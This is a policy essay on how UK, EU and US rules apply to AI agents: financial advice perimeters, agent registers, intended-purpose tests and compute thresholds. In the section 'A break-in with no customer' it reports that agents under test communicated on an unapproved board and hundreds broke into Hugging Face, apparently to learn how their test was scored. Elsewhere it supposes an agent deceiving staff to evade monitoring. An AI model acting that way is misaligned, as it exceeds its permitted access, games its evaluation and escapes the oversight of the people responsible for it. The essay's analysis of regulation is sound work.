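Contract terms and the critical third parties regime both apply to suppliers of financial firms. A start-up that offers a savings agent directly to the public may not supply any financial firm. If its agent falls just short of regulated advice, the start-up may not need authorisation either.

The designated activities regime is one way to fill that gap. The Treasury names an activity, and the FCA can then make rules for anyone who carries it on, without requiring full authorisation. The Treasury has already used the regime for short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall. The regime applies to activities, so it has no list of companies that an AI developer would have to join. In July 2026, Mills listed it among the tools the FCA should prepare in case AI services outside the perimeter begin to harm consumers. He also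 recommended that the FCA seek direct powers under the regime, so that it could act without relying on the Treasury.

If the Treasury designated the activity of moving a consumer's savings through an AI agent, the FCA could require every provider to set a spending limit, keep a log and give the customer a way to stop the agent. The start-up would have to build those three things, but it wouldn't need to satisfy the FCA about its capital, managers or business model before launch. That would be cheaper for the start-up and quicker for the FCA, though the woman would have less protection than an authorised firm would give her.

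The main objection is that firms already have too many overlapping duties. Reed and colleagues give the example of an EU bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Data protection law, the AI Act, consumer credit rules, equality law and rules on investment services may all apply to the bank, and the regulators enforcing them can ask incompatible questions about the same system. If the bank finds bias while monitoring the system for one regulator, it may have produced evidence that it breached two other regulators' rules.

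The objection has a fairly good answer under the designated activities regime. The FCA would write the new rules and already writes most of the conduct rules for banks, so it could accept a bank's existing controls where they do the same job. Similarly, the EU has put financial regulators in charge of enforcing the AI Act against financial firms. Neither arrangement removes the overlap with data protection law, which has its own regulators in both the UK and the EU.

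### A register of agents

All these rules apply to a company or an activity, but Hadfield proposes that the agent itself should also have an official identity. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who imagined giving an agent $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million by selling things online. Such an agent might order goods from a factory, hire a warehouse and take payments from thousands of shoppers. If it never paid the factory, the factory's owner might be able to sue the person who launched the agent, but may have no way of finding out who that is.

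Company law solved a similar problem long ago. A company that does business in an American state must file its name, an address and the name of someone who accepts legal papers on its behalf. A creditor can use this public record instead of tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield wants agents to have public, durable and traceable identification for the same purpose. A register would name an accountable person or business for each agent and show where to send legal papers.

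Registration doesn't settle who should pay for the harm an agent does. A legislature could make either the user or the developer of the underlying model liable for everything the agent does, and the register would then have to name that party. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to be able to sue and be sued themselves, as companies can. Such an agent would need assets or insurance to pay its debts. In the UK, the Law Commission holds that AI systems have no legal personality, so for now a person or company has to answer for them.

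In finance, the record would need to contain more than a name and an address. Mills wants an agent's identity to link it to a particular customer and to that customer's mandate, which sets out what the agent is allowed to do, within what limits, and how the customer can cancel the mandate. The UK has no register of agent operators. When a bank receives a payment order from an agent, it can't verify who is behind the agent or tell the agent from an impostor.

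Private companies are starting to fill the gap. Mastercard and Visa are testing payments by agents, and Stripe and OpenAI have written a protocol for shopping agents. Mills complains that the identity systems now in development don't work with each other, and that each platform's rules will determine who bears a loss. He would build common standards into Open Finance, the FCA's project to let customers share their financial data between firms, though he admits that agents may spread faster than the project. Hadfield points out that a private register can bind only those who join it, so it does little for a stranger harmed by an agent.

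### Agents that don't register

A criminal won't register the agent he uses to empty people's accounts, so the register could end up listing only the agents that nobody was worried about.

Hadfield replies that everyone who deals with an agent should have a duty to check its registration. In many countries an employer can face a penalty for failing to check that a new employee has the right to work. In the same way, a bank would have to check an agent's registration before accepting its orders. An unregistered agent could still run, but it would struggle to open an account or sign a contract. Regulators could also revoke an agent's registration if it broke the law, and honest businesses would then stop dealing with it. A foreign developer would have to register to reach British customers, even if no British official could inspect its offices.

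Activity-based and entity-based rules could both miss the hobbyist's savings agent, but registration could catch it because the agent still has to send an order to a bank. If the bank had to refuse orders from unregistered agents, someone would have to register this one in their own name before it could move the woman's £20,000.

The reply is much weaker where the agent doesn't need anyone's consent. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers bypasses any registration check. An agent can also log in to a bank with a customer's password, and the bank may not know that it should check for registration. To stop this, banks would have to get better at spotting software that poses as a person, and registered agents would need a credential that is hard to steal or copy. Registration is therefore most promising for payments and accounts, where a regulated firm already controls access.

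Frequent checks also create work for businesses. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a similar register for advanced AI models. She suggests that a buyer's software might have to confirm a model's registration every time it uses the model. A large bank could easily automate this kind of check, but a corner shop that gets an order from a customer's shopping agent would need its payment company to do it.

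### How many agents is that?

An agent can start ten copies of itself in seconds, whereas a company has to file more papers to become ten companies. Hadfield doesn't explain how her register would count the copies. The numbers could be very large. By Mills's figures, agents started 120 million transactions through the Chinese payment service Alipay in one week of February 2026.

A register could list every running copy of an agent. That would make it easy to trace one bad order, but the register would soon fill up with copies that existed for a few seconds, and an operator who lost one registration could start another copy. The register could instead list each product once, however many people used it, but revoking the entry would stop every copy, including those managing other customers' savings properly.

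The customer's mandate may be a better unit for financial limits. Suppose the woman lets her agent spend up to £500 a day, and it makes ten copies of itself to deal with ten companies. Together the copies could spend £5,000 a day if each had its own limit, but only £500 if the limit belonged to her mandate. A register could use both units. It would hold an entry for the product, which regulators could revoke if the design was faulty, and a mandate for each customer, which the customer could cancel.

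Recruited agents need different treatment, because another company may run them. The savings agent might hire a tax agent to work out what the woman would owe on her interest. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may pick an untrustworthy helper. The duty to check registrations could apply too, so that the savings agent's provider would be at fault if its agent hired an unregistered one. The savings agent also shouldn't be able to pass on more authority than it has. If the tax agent made a costly mistake, the woman could complain to the provider she chose, which could try to recover the money from the tax agent's operator, much as a builder is responsible to a homeowner for the electrician he brought in.

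Mills says regulators may have little idea how many firms depend on the same model until something goes wrong. If each entry in the register also named the model behind the agent, regulators could count the agents that run on each model, and the Treasury would have better evidence for deciding which AI developers are critical.

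## What activity-based rules miss when an agent can do almost anything

Most definitions of a regulated activity are written for people who intend to carry it out. A financial adviser knows that she is giving advice, and so does her client. A general-purpose agent may help one person with a rash, a holiday and a pension in a single evening, and its developer may not have planned for any of these uses. Lawmakers can try to cover such an agent by naming the kind of service it provides, but a company may then offer much the same service in a form the definition leaves out. They can instead define the activity by its effect on people's lives, but that definition may also cover a corner shop that uses software to write a job advert.

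### Where the Mills Review found strain

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, examines where Britain's financial regulatory perimeter starts to miss things. It looks ahead to 2030 and beyond. Mills's team received 140 written submissions, held meetings and roundtables, ran focus groups, compared other countries' approaches and used a consumer survey commissioned for the review. These sources are good evidence of what firms worry about and what customers believe. They provide less evidence of harm, because agents that run a customer's finances were only beginning to appear.

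Mills names his five levels of autonomy after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. He then judges how well five parts of the regulatory framework would work at each level.

| Part of the framework | 1: Operator | 2: Collaborator | 3: Consultant | 4: Approver | 5: Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure | Pressure | Possible mismatch |
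| Line between advice and guidance | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure | Possible arbitrage |
| Senior managers' accountability | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure | Possible system-wide failure |

The Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers apply to firms that the FCA has already authorised, and Mills expects both to work well until the fourth level. The perimeter, which determines whether a company needs authorisation at all, becomes harder to apply at the second level. Software that compares accounts still mostly gives information at that point, but the order in which it lists them influences the customer. At the third level, its recommendations start to look like regulated advice. Mills thinks that by the fifth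 level, AI platforms could become the main way people reach financial services, and the companies with the most influence over customers could be outside the perimeter.

So the duties themselves seem to be in better shape than the definitions that decide who owes them. That is awkward for activity-based regulation, which depends on those definitions. (Operational resilience is under strain from the start for a different reason, the industry's reliance on a few suppliers.)

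The table records Mills's judgements, most of which he hedges, and one is hard to reconcile with the law. An agent at the fifth level may order payments and switch investments, which are more clearly regulated activities than chatting about funds. Agents may therefore be more likely to fall within the perimeter as they gain autonomy, and one that handles the whole task probably would. A gap is more likely when one company's assistant persuades the woman with £20,000 to buy a fund and another company's app carries out the order. The company that persuaded her may need no permission, since the regulated company only followed her instructions.

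### Advice from something that isn't an adviser

Mills calls the assistant's side of such a conversation "advice-like". British law has recently allowed authorised firms to offer targeted support, which means recommending a course of action to a group of customers with shared features. The woman's bank could use it to tell her what might suit people in their thirties with a lot of cash. A general assistant can go further, because she may have told it about her salary, her debts and the house she hopes to buy. Regulated firms told Mills that they are not allowed to offer help this personal, while AI platforms can have a similar influence without similar duties.

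The law as written applies no less strictly to the AI company. As an earlier section explained, an unauthorised business can need permission to give an opinion on a particular fund, even if the opinion isn't tailored to the customer. But the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer, asked a selection of widely available models for specific financial advice and argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

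The FCA expects to regulate tools that a company builds specifically to give financial advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Giving the developer's purpose this much weight has some legal basis, since a company that answers questions about everything may not be carrying on the business of advising on investments. But two apps could then give a customer identical recommendations, and only the one built to give financial advice would need a licence.

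The argument that a general assistant isn't in the advice business also depends on how the assistant makes money. Mills mentions referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing", in which the assistant steers customers towards a chosen provider. If fund companies pay to appear first in an assistant's answers, its developer will find it harder to say that the assistant merely answers questions. Mills worries that such arrangements could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt.

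Many customers don't know when financial regulation protects them. In Mills's survey, around 26% said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only 40% of respondents correctly said that someone who got advice about investment options from one of these tools would have no formal route to recourse. EconoTimes reports a smaller FCA survey from July 2026, of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

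These figures show confusion, which makes it hard to argue that customers knowingly chose to go without protection, but they don't show that anyone lost money. Drawing the line too widely also has a downside. Only about 9% of UK consumers get traditional regulated advice, and by Mills's figures £300 billion is in accounts that pay little interest. If every mention of a fund required a licence, developers might make their assistants refuse to discuss funds. The woman would be safe from a bad recommendation, but she might leave her £20,000 where it was for another ten years.

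### What the FCA and the Treasury have done since

Mills recommended a review of general-purpose models but left open whether the perimeter should change, as *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) points out. The review would finish by early January 2027 and would look at how people use AI for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might follow. Lawyers would work out how the rules on advice, arranging deals and financial promotions apply to one long conversation in which the subject keeps changing. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

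His longer-term advice was more ambitious. Besides the powers over critical suppliers and designated activities described earlier, he wanted the FCA to have direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, as the CMA does now. The FCA could then deal with a company's conduct without first having to show that the company was giving investment advice.

The FCA has so far kept to the more cautious options on this list. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said it was building six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. She asked general-purpose AI providers for clear disclaimers and said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers, according to EconoTimes. Three days later, in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating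 for legislative change on AI* (2026), the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not press for new legislation. That seems to rule out one of Mills's three options before the review he wanted was due.

The FCA's November statement on agents warned that an app which begins by presenting information can need authorisation once it gains new functions, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports. This warning helps with agents because companies decide whether to build functions such as ordering a payment or arranging a loan. It helps less with an assistant that gives better and more personal answers each year without gaining any new function. The FCA says in its perimeter report that AI makes it "ever more complex" to define what falls inside the regulatory perimeter.

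Changing the perimeter is up to the Treasury and Parliament, and ministers have shown more interest in payments. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published within a fortnight of the Mills Review, discusses the perimeter and the shortage of advice. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026), the plan suggests using a forthcoming Treasury consultation to set up a "trust framework" for payments by agents. A good framework could help the woman's bank identify whose agent it was dealing with, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant that talked her into the fund had been giving advice.

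### The EU's test of intended purpose

The EU's AI Act also explicitly takes the developer's intent into account. A system can count as high-risk because its intended purpose is on the Act's list. The Act defines that purpose as the use that the provider (its term for the developer) intends, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Activity-based rules work well for software with one job. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications knows that recruitment is on the list of regulated activities, and that it must therefore manage the program's risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. But suppose a provider sells an agent as a helper for office work, and a manager gives it 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The agent is now doing the same work as the recruitment program, though its provider may never have mentioned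 hiring.

The Act can be read in two ways when a provider advertises an agent for any office task. On one reading, the agent's purposes include hiring, since hiring is an office task. On the other, the provider has no particular high-risk purpose and so escapes the high-risk duties. A provider whose instructions prohibit using the agent for recruitment has a stronger claim to be exempt, even if some customers ignore them, but regulators could reasonably check whether its sales material gives the opposite impression.

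If the provider does escape the high-risk duties, they may pass to the manager's employer, because the Act treats anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk as its provider. The activity-based rule would then bind the employer, which knows least about the model and would need technical records for an agent it didn't build. The original provider normally has to hand over information to help, but not if it has clearly said that customers mustn't turn the system into a high-risk one. So a sentence in the instructions may protect the original provider both from the high-risk duties and from having to help the customer who takes them on.

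The list also has gaps unrelated to general-purpose agents. It covers software that judges whether a person is creditworthy and software that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that gives investment advice. A bank in Frankfurt could sell an agent expressly to recommend funds and it wouldn't be classified as high-risk, though the EU's separate rules on investment services would still apply to the bank.

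The EU's AI Act partly makes up for this with its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU added these model-based rules because a list of uses didn't fit models that can do many things.

Nobody has yet tested how the list works for agents. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products already under EU safety law. Many of the agents now on sale will be several versions out of date by then.

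### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Ofcom faced a sharper version of the same problem. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, which developed Grok. People could use Grok inside X or through its own website and app.

The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, so Ofcom could examine whether X had done enough to protect people from the images on its network. But the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with other users, searches several websites or databases, or can produce pornography. In February Ofcom said it was therefore unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken a narrower rule,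 which requires services that publish pornography to check their users' ages.

The same model could make the same picture in both places, and the harm to the person in it might be no different. But Parliament had defined the regulated activities as things like hosting and searching, which didn't cover making a picture for one customer. The gap was only in online safety regulation. Making sexual images of children is a crime in Britain whatever software a person uses, and data protection law applies to pictures of real people.

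Supporters of activity-based rules can fairly reply that Parliament chose the wrong activities and can add the right one. Later the same month, the government promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but by then the images had spread. The Act was little more than two years old, and Parliament had passed it almost a year after ChatGPT came out.

The definition also produces odd results for agents. A shopping agent can fall under the Act because it can search, as Ashurst observed, even if the danger comes from something else it can do.

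### Definitions that catch too much

American legislators tried to avoid such gaps by defining activities by their effects. Texas's HB 1709 covered "consequential decisions", meaning AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to things like jobs, insurance, education, housing, healthcare and transport, or on the cost, availability or terms of these services. An AI system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in such a decision.

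A definition like this doesn't depend on what the developer intended or what it calls the product, so it would have covered the office agent that picked ten CVs out of 200. But the word "decision" is hard to apply to agents. A loan officer's refusal of a mortgage is clearly a decision, whereas an agent makes hundreds of small choices on the way to its goal. An agent handling enquiries about a flat for a letting agency might answer some emails before others, offer viewing times and ignore a message it takes for spam. Each choice could affect who gets the flat, but nobody at the agency would think of any of them as a decision about housing.

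The requirement that AI be a "substantial factor" would have excluded some of these choices, but the agency would still have had to work out which ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared this burden would fall on ordinary businesses. It grows as agents take over more of the work, because a person who used to make ten decisions a day now has software that makes a thousand.

Texas dropped this approach in March 2025, when the bill's sponsor introduced a replacement, HB 149, which the governor signed that June. Much of the new law forbids people to develop or use AI with the intention of causing particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination or self-harm. This solves the problem of breadth, since few letting agencies intend to discriminate. But it is a poor fit for agents, because often no person intended the harm in the cases that cause concern.

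Colorado got further with SB 24-205, which became law in May 2024 and used a similar test of consequential decisions. It would have required developers and business users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and business users to write impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They moved the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law, which starts in January 2027, drops the impact assessments and relies more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them request human review.

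So the broad version never applied to a single agent. Its fate shows that such a law is hard to keep on the books, at least in a state that wants to attract technology companies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the law would have worked. Businesses that opposed it predicted high costs, but nobody had the chance to measure them or count the people the law might have protected.

### A break-in with no customer

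In all of these cases, somebody was using the agent or chatbot for a purpose that lawmakers could at least try to name. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

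OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than at stealing the answers.

OpenAI does not seem to have been carrying on any licensed activity. It was testing its own agents, so it wasn't advising customers or making payments. Security companies often break into computers for clients, but they generally rely on the client's consent and don't need a regulator's permission. The high-risk rules in Europe's AI Act wouldn't have helped either, because attacking computers isn't on the list of uses and the Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a system on the market.

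Criminal law is in a sense the purest activity-based rule, since it bans breaking into computers no matter who does it. But American and British hacking law mainly covers people who know or intend what they are doing. If no employee meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, a prosecutor would struggle to say whose intention mattered. Civil claims don't always require intent, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. A lawsuit can compensate a victim and deter other companies, but it comes after the break-in.

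A legislature could fill the gap by licensing a new activity. It might require anyone who has agents practise hacking to keep those agents off the internet, much as laboratories must contain dangerous germs. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI in July without affecting the millions of people who use agents to book trains. This is probably the best reply that supporters of activity-based rules have.

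However, the rule would cover both too much and too little. A university class that sets a weak model simple hacking puzzles is doing the same activity as OpenAI, and would need the same licence unless the law exempted weak models. That exemption would bring back the problem of deciding which models are dangerous. The rule would also miss a capable agent that broke into a computer while doing something else. For example, an agent told to fix a slow website might decide that the quickest way was to get into the hosting company's systems. To cover that case, lawmakers would have to license every use of an agent that *could* break into a computer, which would include most uses of the best general-purpose models.

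The number of agents matters too. Each of the 1,200 agents had a permitted task, and an inspector checking the tasks one by one might have found nothing wrong. Much of the danger came from what the agents did together, which would not have appeared in any description of their separate tasks.

### Evidence that could settle it

For financial advice, the review that Mills proposed could answer much of the question if the FCA collected the right data. The FCA would need a large sample of real conversations about money with general assistants, shared with the customers' consent. Several lawyers could then independently judge whether each conversation contained regulated advice. If they mostly agreed, the existing definition would be clear enough, and any remaining gap would come from how the FCA applies it. If they often disagreed, the definition would need revising.

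The FCA would also have to find out what people did next. It could follow 5,000 people who bought a fund after talking to an assistant, 5,000 who paid an authorised adviser, and 5,000 who left their money in the bank. The comparison would be imperfect because people who pay for advice tend to be richer. But if the assistant's customers did about as well as the adviser's, there would be little reason to extend the perimeter. If they did much worse than people with similar savings and plans who had an adviser, Woodroffe's view that no new legislation is needed would be hard to defend.

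Evidence on how broadly activity-based rules apply should start to arrive from Colorado in 2027. The useful figures will be how many businesses change anything because of the new law, and how many of those were using AI for something that could seriously harm a person. In the EU, the useful figure after December 2027 will be how many agents people use for hiring or credit decisions even though the provider maintains that neither was an intended purpose.

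To track harms that don't involve a customer, regulators would have to collect reports of serious incidents involving agents from every industry and note what each agent was supposed to be doing at the time. Rusu's proposal that firms report near misses would cover only finance. If most serious incidents happened during advice, lending, hiring and other activities that a legislature can list, better definitions would deal with most of the danger. If many happened as the Hugging Face break-in did, inside a company testing its own agents, a longer list of activities would do little to prevent similar incidents.

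## What entity-based rules miss when capable agents spread

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 aren't frontier models under the definition in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, because they took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. Some of them were still advances on anything previously available to the public. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and credited rapid progress in training methods.

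The figure can fairly be compared with the legal threshold because Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as the legal count does. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) reports this in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less". Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used for Claude have typically been too high. Outsiders trying to work out which Claude models the laws covered could easily have got it wrong.

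### One model above the line

Anthropic is probably still legally a frontier developer, because the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, thinks Anthropic may well have used more than 10^26 operations on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably on Opus 5.5.

His guesses about the older Opus 4 models show how a leading model can end up just below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is:

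training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Nesov now guesses that these models have about 450 billion active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses on any one piece of text) and trained on 60 tokens (word fragments) per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. Multiplying 6 by 450 billion by 27 trillion gives about 7 × 10^25, roughly a quarter below the line before counting any reinforcement learning.

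Suppose a developer has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and six others with less than 10^26 each. The state laws cover this developer, but most of their duties concern only the large model. The developer must publish a report when it releases that model, but not the other six. According to a legal summary on LexBlog, California's law also doesn't require it to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. If an agent running on one of the six deceived the developer's staff to get around their monitoring, the state might never find out.

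So the law would cover the right company but exclude most of what it makes. The variant that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed, in which one model above the line brings duties for the whole company, would largely fix this. It would fail only if the developer kept every model below the line, which gets easier as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then cut the computing needed to about a third. If he is right, a developer that knew those methods could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 operations. Another similar improvement would put such a model well below the line.

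Legislators can change the threshold, but not quickly. An early version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly analysis records that legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so a new threshold needs a new statute. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the recommendations should make sure that "frontier model" means a model at the frontier of AI development. On 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, the department stopped taking comments for its first report.

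Replacing computing power with another measure of training might not help. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies could pace themselves with voluntary limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A legislature could borrow the idea. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's reply. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while its GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite having a better loss. A threshold based on loss alone would have missed the skills that reinforcement learning added, which are often the ones an agent needs.

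### What a test of revenue or spending would change

A rich company stays above a revenue threshold even if better training methods reduce the computing power its models need. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, 130 times the $500 million threshold in the state laws. But those laws don't cover a company that keeps every model below their computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

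A spending test also works fairly well for the largest developers. The final training run is only part of a research budget, which also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a model may be expensive to develop even if its final training run is cheap.

The table compares the tests for four imaginary companies.

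| Company | State laws: a model above 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Revenue above $500 million, for anyone who trains general-purpose models | Spending above $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with one model above the line and six below | Covered, but mainly for one model | Covered | Covered |
| Large developer with all seven models below the line | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
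| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, whose one strong model is below the line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company with $5 billion in revenue that builds agents on other companies' models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Kaplan's disclosure is a good reason to identify the largest developers by revenue or spending rather than computing power. It is also a reason to worry about the start-up, because the methods that save Anthropic money can do the same for other developers once they learn them. How much that matters depends on how far behind the smaller developers are.

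### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable (open-weight) model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the date a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

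These figures depend partly on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. Raschka also warns that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

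Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete. Closed models have doubled that task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to the four months it cites from the research group Epoch AI. By Mozilla's figures, open models are also improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though one unusually good closed model could make that projection wrong.

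For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). This is probably the most useful estimate here, because a general index can hide a weakness in the one skill that worries a regulator. Relatedly, Cloutier and colleagues regard benchmarks as products of the period in which they were written.

A rule aimed only at the largest developers controls a dangerous ability only until others have it, so a short gap between the best public models and downloadable ones weakens the rule. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at six or seven months, people will be able to download models as good at hacking as July's best public models by about February 2027. One of the models used in the break-in was unreleased, so matching it will take longer. Once downloadable models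 do match it, the same kind of attack could come from somebody's rented server, even if a law made OpenAI isolate its agents perfectly.

The gap between downloadable models and the best public models is also short compared with the law's reporting schedule. A downloadable model could match today's best public models at about the time a large developer's next quarterly risk summary is due.

But the gap also gives these rules some value. If a large developer promptly reports that its agents can now break into hospital systems, hospitals may have a few months to prepare before everyone else's agents can do it. The state laws' much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents are more useful for this than the quarterly summaries.

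Downloadable models may also be well below the computing threshold. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon's Ergo as having 55 billion active parameters. By the same rule of thumb, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, eleven times Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models. Unless reinforcement learning added an enormous amount of computation, Ergo isn't a frontier model under any of the three state laws, even though one of the richest companies in the world published it.

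### The people a threshold leaves out

Most businesses that offer agents don't train models. A company with five employees might build a bookkeeping agent on someone else's model and connect it to clients' email and bank accounts. Those permissions let the agent empty an account, but granting them takes no training, so it adds nothing to the count of computing operations. Even retraining the model slightly wouldn't bring the company under California's law, which covers only those who have used, or plan to use, the full 10^26 operations themselves.

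Many of the well-known products in the AI Agent Index run on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models but come from other companies. Staufer and colleagues also recorded what each company had published about safety. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the thirty agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the thirteen most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

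That pattern supports both sides of the argument. Rules for three large companies would affect the models behind nearly all of these agents. But those companies already publish more than the rest, and a law limited to them would place no requirements on the businesses that publish least. The index is limited as evidence because Staufer and colleagues chose widely used agents. It wouldn't include a bookkeeping agent with forty customers or a hobbyist's savings agent.

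Private users are harder still to cover. A developer can suspend the account of someone who runs an agent on its closed model, but a downloaded model doesn't require an account. The user doesn't need a data centre either, because companies such as Fireworks run open models for anyone who pays. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August 2026 Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Most of that is surely ordinary work, but it shows that many people already use models without dealing with the organisation that trained them.

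Some of the missing organisations are large but foreign, though a law can formally cover them. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act applies to providers based anywhere if they put a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. But once Moonshot has published a model's weights, people in Paris or Chicago can keep using them whether or not Moonshot does business there or responds to regulators.

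Finally, an agent may have no known organisation behind it. Suppose someone rents a server under a false name, starts an agent on a downloaded model and abandons it. The agent goes on sending fraudulent invoices until the rental ends. Regulators have nobody to bind with an entity-based rule or to punish under an activity-based rule against fraud. The company renting out the server could switch it off, but neither a spending threshold nor a training compute threshold requires it to look for such agents. Hadfield's proposed remedy, registering agents, would help only where the agent needs somebody else's cooperation.

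### Are rules for the largest developers still worth having?

A vending machine experiment illustrates why good rules for the developer may not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office, where it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who asked. Months later, Anthropic added better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the office shop's results improved substantially. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

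Two offices are a small sample, and journalists may have tried harder than Anthropic's staff to trick the machine. But such differences between settings matter because a developer can test an agent in one place and its customers will use it in thousands of others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss dangers that arise once an agent is in use. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies each contribute part of an agent, so making one of them disclose what it knows doesn't settle who is responsible for the whole.

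The criticism is aimed at the EU's AI Act, which at least spreads its duties along the supply chain. It applies more strongly to a law that gives duties only to large developers, because such a law leaves out most of the parties involved.

The evidence on open models supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply that rules for the largest developers are necessary though not sufficient, because the largest companies still reach new abilities first. It supports less well their suggestion of a second entity-based law for smaller companies with risky models. Developers of strong open models are still few enough to list, and Mozilla counts sixteen notable open releases, so the law might work for them. But it wouldn't work for the businesses and private users who turn those models into agents, because there are far too many for officials to examine one by one.

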